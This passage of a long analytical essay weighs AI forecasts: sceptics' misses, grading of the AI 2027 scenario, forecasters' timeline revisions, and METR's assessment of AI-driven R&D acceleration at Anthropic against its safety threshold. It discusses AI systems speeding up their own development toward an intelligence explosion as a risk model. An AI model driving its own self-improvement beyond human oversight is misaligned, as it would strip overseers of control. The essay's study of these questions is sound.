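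That version of the argument requires every important ability to keep improving until it passes the human level. Alexander accepts that AI systems are currently far better at some tasks than at others, but expects further progress to lift even their weakest skills above ours. But as in Walsh's argument about diminishing returns, a skill can keep improving forever without reaching the human level if its gains shrink fast enough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising errors in others. Alexander replies that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off just below human level. That is fair, but it is weaker than evidence that progress won't level off there.

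The GPT comparison also doesn't refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment. Alexander's most impressive example is the Navier–Stokes result, but mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, while researchers in medicine and engineering often have to wait for real-world results. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could advance fields where researchers spend much of their time collecting data.

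Even if Alexander is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that AI will destroy humanity, which is what the two men mainly disagree about. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the probability of that at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). We can't judge whether 20% is a good estimate from test scores or from the fact that Pinker underestimated language models.

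### Were the sceptics right about the economy?

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. Todd also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Predicting little change is usually safe, but the sceptics deserve some credit because some well-known people were predicting the opposite, including Altman with his forecast about AI agents in the workforce.

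People sometimes confuse predictions about jobs with predictions about AI's ability. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The increase is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show how well the software read scans, since hospitals could use excellent software and still need more doctors.

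AI revenue can also grow fast while the economy stays largely unchanged. Annualized revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of the American economy's annual output of roughly $30 trillion. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach about a tenth of the economy's present size in five years. Five straight doublings are far from certain, but the example shows why small effects in 2026 are weak evidence of how large the effects will be in 2031.

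The sceptics' correct forecasts fit two explanations for the small effects. Companies may be slow to adopt new tools, in which case the effects could grow even if AI stopped improving. Or the tests may leave out abilities that most jobs require, such as noticing a mistake in the middle of a long project, in which case higher scores may change little.

### Which part of the singularity thesis do the critics' errors support?

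The underestimates are good evidence that AI will keep improving at a fast, steady rate, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will go on to improve themselves in an intelligence explosion. Researchers could have achieved high scores on FrontierMath with more computing power and better training methods, whether or not AI will ever take over their work.

Suppose that in early 2025 someone thought there was a 50% chance that the fast trend would continue. If it did, they saw a 40% chance that it would eventually lead to an intelligence explosion, and if it did not, they saw no chance of one. Their overall probability of an explosion was therefore 20%. Suppose also that the test results of 2026 were 90% likely if the trend continued and 20% likely if it did not. The chance that the trend is continuing then becomes

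(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The probability of an explosion rises to 0.40 × 0.82, or about 33%, only because an explosion depends on the trend. Even if every critic's forecast turned out too low, the probability could approach 40% but never exceed it. To justify a higher probability, the person would need evidence that AI systems were themselves speeding up the research.

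Progress faster than the trend might be such evidence, and Todd says he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration. But companies can also speed up progress by spending more on computers or hiring more researchers, and a model's score doesn't show how much of the development work AI did.

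## How should a detailed scenario such as AI 2027 be graded?

*AI 2027* tells a story about AI month by month, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, so readers can compare it with events as they happen. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style.

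In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents can do all of its coding, and over the rest of the year AI advances to superintelligence. The story has two endings. AI 2027 also gives figures for test scores, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up research.

*AI 2027* did not claim that all this would probably happen by 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance, had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

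The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. This person thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027, so its absence by then would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

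### Why is a detailed story unlikely but easy to check?

Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, because the details must all come true. If a scenario makes twenty independent predictions and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The predictions in *AI 2027* are not independent, since fast progress would make many of them come true. But the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. Readers can easily forget this, because a vivid scenario often feels more probable than a vague one.

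Detail also makes the scenario testable. Readers in 2026 can't check a forecast that AI will transform the world by 2040 if it includes nothing else, whereas *AI 2027* makes dozens of statements about 2026. It would be unreasonable to call the scenario a failure because one of them was wrong.

The statements that readers could check by late 2026 were the safest ones. The AI Futures Project starts its role-playing exercises based on the scenario in April 2027 because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of the scenario's intelligence explosion comes after that. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is therefore evidence that the authors understood how AI was progressing, but it hardly tests their account of what happens once AI takes over the research.

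### How do the authors measure pace?

A hit-or-miss grade treats a prediction that comes true two months late the same as one that never comes true. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, used a different measure. They converted each quantity into a pace, where 1 means that the world is on the scenario's schedule, 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast, and 2 means twice as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

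pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time the world took to reach it

For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so events moved at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the predicted pace. A grader who marked predictions only as right or wrong would record just that the June prediction was wrong.

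The pace is harder to calculate when actual progress has not yet reached the predicted level. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That was 2.5 of the 13 percentage points predicted, which gives a pace of about 0.19 if the scenario's score rose in a straight line. If the scenario's score rose slowly at first and then faster, the same result would give a higher pace.

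Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the separate paces and, in February 2026, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

They also graded predictions that had no numbers, and judged most of those for 2025 to be on schedule. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but that few people would use them, which was largely right. It also predicted that programmers would give coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs. They found no sign that this was especially common but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct, a generous reading of the kind Kurzweil gave his own predictions. They were stricter about the mid-2026 section, in which the Chinese government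 merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and called it "more of a miss".

Pace can't describe an error like the one about China, because the predicted event may never happen. Kokotajlo's method allows for this in principle, since he first asks whether events are roughly following the scenario and measures the pace only if they are. But he doesn't say how many wrong predictions would mean that they aren't. Without such a limit, any pace above zero just moves the predicted date later, and no result would show that the scenario was wrong.

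### How much does the averaging matter?

Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% gives equal weight to categories of predictions, such as revenue or test scores. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two methods can give different results when some categories contain more predictions than others. For example, if four predictions about computing power have a pace of 0.9 and one about research speed has a pace of 0.2, the average of the five predictions is 0.76, while the average of the two categories is 0.55. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the category average the better indicator, even though it gives AI 2027 a lower score.

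The choice matters because the authors use the pace to work out new dates. The scenario starts in April 2025 (2025.25) and has full automation of coding at about the start of 2027, so at a constant pace the new date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

Replacing 2027 with 2028 gives the date for superintelligence, which the scenario reaches at about the end of 2027.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
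|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest of the main averages, February 2026 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February 2026 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of individual predictions, February 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions, February 2026 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range, August 2026 | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

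The four February figures all come from the same evidence, yet the dates they imply for superintelligence span about a year and a half. The pace may also change. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that they put full coding automation in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

Part of the later improvement may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The August grading dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which included the very low result on SWE-bench. This made sense because the aim was to see how the world compared with the scenario in 2026. But the August range and the February figure measure slightly different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

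The blog Second Thoughts made a more serious objection to the 65%. It pointed out that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall figure mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. Uplift is central to the scenario because it drives the intelligence explosion. It is therefore the main figure for judging whether AI has begun to improve itself, though the overall average is a reasonable measure of whether AI is improving roughly as predicted.

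The uplift figure was low partly because the authors had decided that their estimate for early 2025, the start of the scenario, was too high. By their new estimate, AI at the end of 2025 was providing about as much help as they had originally thought it provided in April. A single number for pace can't distinguish a wrong starting point from slow progress.

The revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. That ranking is fair relative to the other forecasts, most of which were much too low, but it covers only the months before the scenario's events become extraordinary.

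### What was wrong with the timeline model?

AI 2027 based its dates partly on a model of the time horizon, and critics especially disputed the model's faster-than-exponential curve. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 13.6 months, compared with 15 on an ordinary exponential, so the two curves would be hard to distinguish in early data. But the faster curve fits infinitely many doublings into 50 months, so the horizon is infinite by then, while on the ordinary exponential it has grown by a factor of 1,024.

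The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months however capable AI is at the start, whether it begins with tasks that take a person one minute or one hour. The conclusion therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter. Defenders can answer that an AI system better than people at everything could complete tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point if such a system is possible. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

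In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that OpenAI's newest models fit the team's faster curve rather than the usual seven-month doubling. This supported the team's view that the horizon was growing faster than before, but there was too little data to show that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

A published graph of the AI 2027 forecast later turned out not to show a real output of the model behind it. By February 2026, the 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model itself. The same measurements were therefore either well behind schedule or slightly ahead, depending on the curve. Lifland and colleagues now list the disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

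Even forecasters who worked on the project disagreed with its dates. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped write the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected. Lifland also thought his model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, was too early, and he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he might have missed.

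Another criticism is that time horizons overstate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI completes much shorter research tasks than the curve implies, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Real tasks are messier than test questions that a computer can mark. His evidence is closer to what the scenario describes than test scores are, but it includes little about Anthropic, which has published less detailed data.

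### How have the authors' dates changed?

The authors have changed their dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Their later posts emphasize two other milestones:

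- An **automated coder** is an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
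|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (previously end of 2028) | 2027 (previously about 2030) |

During 2025, the forecast dates moved later faster than time passed. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI grew from a little over three years to nearly five. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of the timeline model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)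 then moved the dates earlier.

Some newspapers made the change in the forecast look larger than it was by comparing the old modal year, 2027, with a new median. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) likewise contrasted a "prophesied" AGI in 2027 with a new range of 2029 to 2032. The forecasters object that they were never confident of 2027. But they chose the title *AI 2027*, and they admit that they did not display their medians prominently.

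In August 2026 they adopted a simpler main method. If AI makes programmers twice as productive, the uplift is 2 and the gain is uplift − 1, or 1. They assume that this gain grows exponentially, so the time until an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were 4, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the date would be September 2027. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

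Three forecasts, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasts were not independent, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Less than three months later the authors changed their dates sharply, mainly because the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

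As recently as February, an assessment had found uplift far behind schedule. The two measures differ, since making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by less than 1.7 times. Still, the reversal shows that it is risky to assume a quantity will keep changing at its past pace.

The observed speed-up also counts against the forecasters' own model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One of their new forecasts uses the same model but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and its median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Having predicted the speed-up so poorly, the model is a doubtful guide to what comes next, although the forecasters' simpler extrapolations also gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

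### When is a revision just an excuse?

Critics can fairly ask what would show that these forecasters were wrong. In *my ai predictions for 2027*, a sceptic imagines gloating at Christmas 2027 about being right. One of the team replied that they all expected AI to take longer than 2027 too. To the sceptic, this can look like a bet the team cannot lose, because they can say they predicted AGI if it arrives in 2027 and point to their later medians if it doesn't.

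The authors answer that forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. Someone who ignored a doubling in the pace of research would certainly be a worse forecaster. But people can call a change of mood a response to evidence. As with excuses for a missed date, it helps to ask whether the forecaster said in advance which observations would move the date, in which direction and by roughly how much.

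The November revision does fairly well on this test. In August the authors had named uplift as their preferred measure, and anyone could see from their formula that a higher uplift meant an earlier date. They had also published probabilities that showed how surprising the new estimate was. Some of their older revisions do badly. Lifland moved his median from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, and writes that he has forgotten exactly why. He thinks the second move came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. His move to 2033 in July 2025 had clearer reasons, but one was correcting errors in the model, which counts against the original forecast.

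The direction of a forecaster's revisions also matters, because if outsiders can tell which way the next one will go, the forecaster should already have made it. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then rose to the end of 2030. After that, his dates moved earlier again. These revisions went in both directions, so they don't look like repeated postponements of a failed prophecy, but swings this large show that none of the dates deserved much confidence.

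The forecasters have also made their predictions conditional. Since August 2026 they have predicted what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically possible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The condition makes sense, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that even the head of Anthropic is calling for a slowdown. But if 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, people will argue about whether a pause of a few weeks counted as substantial. The forecasters could prevent that argument by saying now how long a pause would have to last to count.

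Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their dates in November should have done so months earlier. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. The AI Futures Project could reply that a company's statements about itself deserve less trust than an outside investigation. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he is less confident of the new date than the project is.

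Mowshowitz also argues that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what happens next is. This is largely right for someone deciding how to prepare, because a forecaster's old mistakes do not make a real danger smaller. He recommends plans that would work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. But most people can't inspect the evidence from inside AI companies, so a forecaster's record still matters to them. Mowshowitz also appeals to past errors when he tells people surprised by METR's report that their earlier estimates must have been mistaken.

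## Do current measurements show self-reinforcing progress?

If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, as the feedback claim holds, the growth rate itself should rise, rather than stay constant as in plain exponential growth, and AI should be the cause. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. METR tried to measure this effect in a study of Anthropic that led the *AI 2027* forecasters to move their dates.

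A higher growth rate, even if AI caused it, would not be enough to confirm that progress is self-reinforcing, because the rise may happen only once. Suppose a new tool makes researchers twice as fast but never improves after that. Progress then continues at twice its old pace, which is ordinary exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. In a self-reinforcing process, the faster progress also produces a better tool, which raises the pace again.

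### When does the loop sustain itself?

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and that capability doubles when the same computers can do twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI also works twice as fast. The time a doubling takes, divided by the time the previous one took, is therefore

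2^(1/r) / 2

This is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1, so progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of capability. In this table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates |
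| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is exponential |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows down |

In the last row, AI systems still improve themselves, but there is no intelligence explosion. The first row shows that an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, since each doubling there takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before.

It is hard to work out r from recent progress. People still do much of the research, and companies keep buying more computers, so progress can speed up for a while even if r is below 1.

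### How does METR measure the time horizon?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

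METR then fits an S-curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model reaches 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

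METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by hours. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about that level. The time horizon has therefore become least reliable in the period when AI may have begun to speed up its own development.

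The growth rate also depends on where the trend starts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three doubling times for the 50% horizon. The last column of this table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month of full-time work.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From five hours to one month of work |
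|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

METR corrected its method in March, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Horizons have still grown faster since 2024 than before, though the doubling times alone don't show why.

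Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One new method can explain a faster pace from 2024 onward without AI speeding up research.

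### How fast is the Epoch Capabilities Index rising?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of task than METR's horizon. Epoch uses all the available scores to estimate a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so it can compare models scored on different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The speed-up therefore shows on a graph that starts in 2023 but not on one that starts in late 2024, where the line is fairly straight.

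A straight line on this index still means exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon doubles about every seven and a half months, and at 14 points a year, it doubles about every four months. These figures are close to METR's, but the agreement only modestly confirms them because both measures cover many of the same models.

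The conversion is riskier for the newest models. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so nobody can check whether five points still equal one doubling of the horizon at that length.

### Did Anthropic's progress double in pace?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of a more recent acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

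METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It based this conclusion mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

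The size of the acceleration depends on which models and dates the comparison includes:

| Models | Comparison | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best model from any developer (ECI) | After April 2024, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |
| Best model from any developer (ECI) | Within the period since September 2024 | Roughly steady |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones (AECI) | Recent progress, compared with the earlier trend | 1.7 times as fast |
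| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones (AECI) | After October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |
| Models from all developers, in METR's analysis | Recent progress, compared with the earlier trend | 1.4 times as fast |

METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

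Another explanation, according to Naam, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. If the industry's best models improve by 14 points a year, and a company that starts 8 points behind draws level in a year, its score rises by 22 points. That is about 1.6 times as fast as the industry's best, even though the industry hasn't sped up. The company's pace would fall back once it had caught up. Todd had raised the same possibility for Anthropic's revenue earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He also warned that the jump in capability with Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it.

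METR's data partly answer Todd's warning. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation fails once the newer internal models are included. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. The case for a lasting change of pace therefore relies heavily on a few models that the public can't test.

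The AECI also has limits as a measure of research progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks with easily verified results and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But METR also gave reasons why the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

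### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only 0.24 of the old pace, while if it is 3 times, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. This range doesn't include the considerable uncertainty about the 80% itself.

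METR reached its figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

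Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported much larger effects. In informal polls, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and a speedup for individuals is not the same as a speedup for the company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the small sample and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, which Anthropic was using to argue that the risk was low.

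The amount of code that staff write is easier to measure, but hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what this would mean for a researcher's total output with a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is about 2.8. The formula assumes that the new code is as useful, line for line, as the old. Anthropic doubts this, and says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If useful output rose only fourfold, the uplift would be 2.

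Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally, the same kind of formula implies that an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A large increase in code can therefore come with a much smaller speedup in model progress.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Suppose a company's research inputs used to double every year and now double every six months. If the returns stay the same, progress will be twice as fast even if AI contributes nothing.

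This explanation is more compatible with METR's than it seems. METR excluded faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Some of that spending pays for AI to do research, so an economist could count it as an input while METR counts its effects as AI's contribution. Naam acknowledges that the economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what Anthropic's spending would have achieved without AI, which the public figures don't show.

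### How much depends on trusting METR?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

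This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the conclusion is still hard to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of them. Another group of experts might have reached a different figure from the same files.

METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because it accepted no payment and its conclusions went against what it had expected. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's explanation that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. METR also criticized its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August understated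 the acceleration.

But METR was not fully independent. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. These facts don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they matter more than usual because outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

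The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company says it will have reached "dramatic acceleration" when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August it said publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

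In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the published report that Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The data can't reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, since anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising.

### Why does AI still fail at short research tasks?

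Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research than on tests. He says AI completes 80% of real tasks at Google only when they would take a person about nine minutes or less. His figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, which is higher than the one OpenAI reported because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

He compares these figures with the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores, which are about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and about six hours for Google (41 times as long). The curve in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

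Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR records how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the field may be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google time their tasks by their own experts, accounting for this difference could reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. The rest may come from real differences in difficulty, since a researcher's request may be vague or depend on something a colleague said last week.

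A gap in task length is compatible with fast progress. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, performance on real tasks is about 20 months behind performance on tests. OpenAI's gap widened between June and October 2026, which is stronger evidence of slow progress. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

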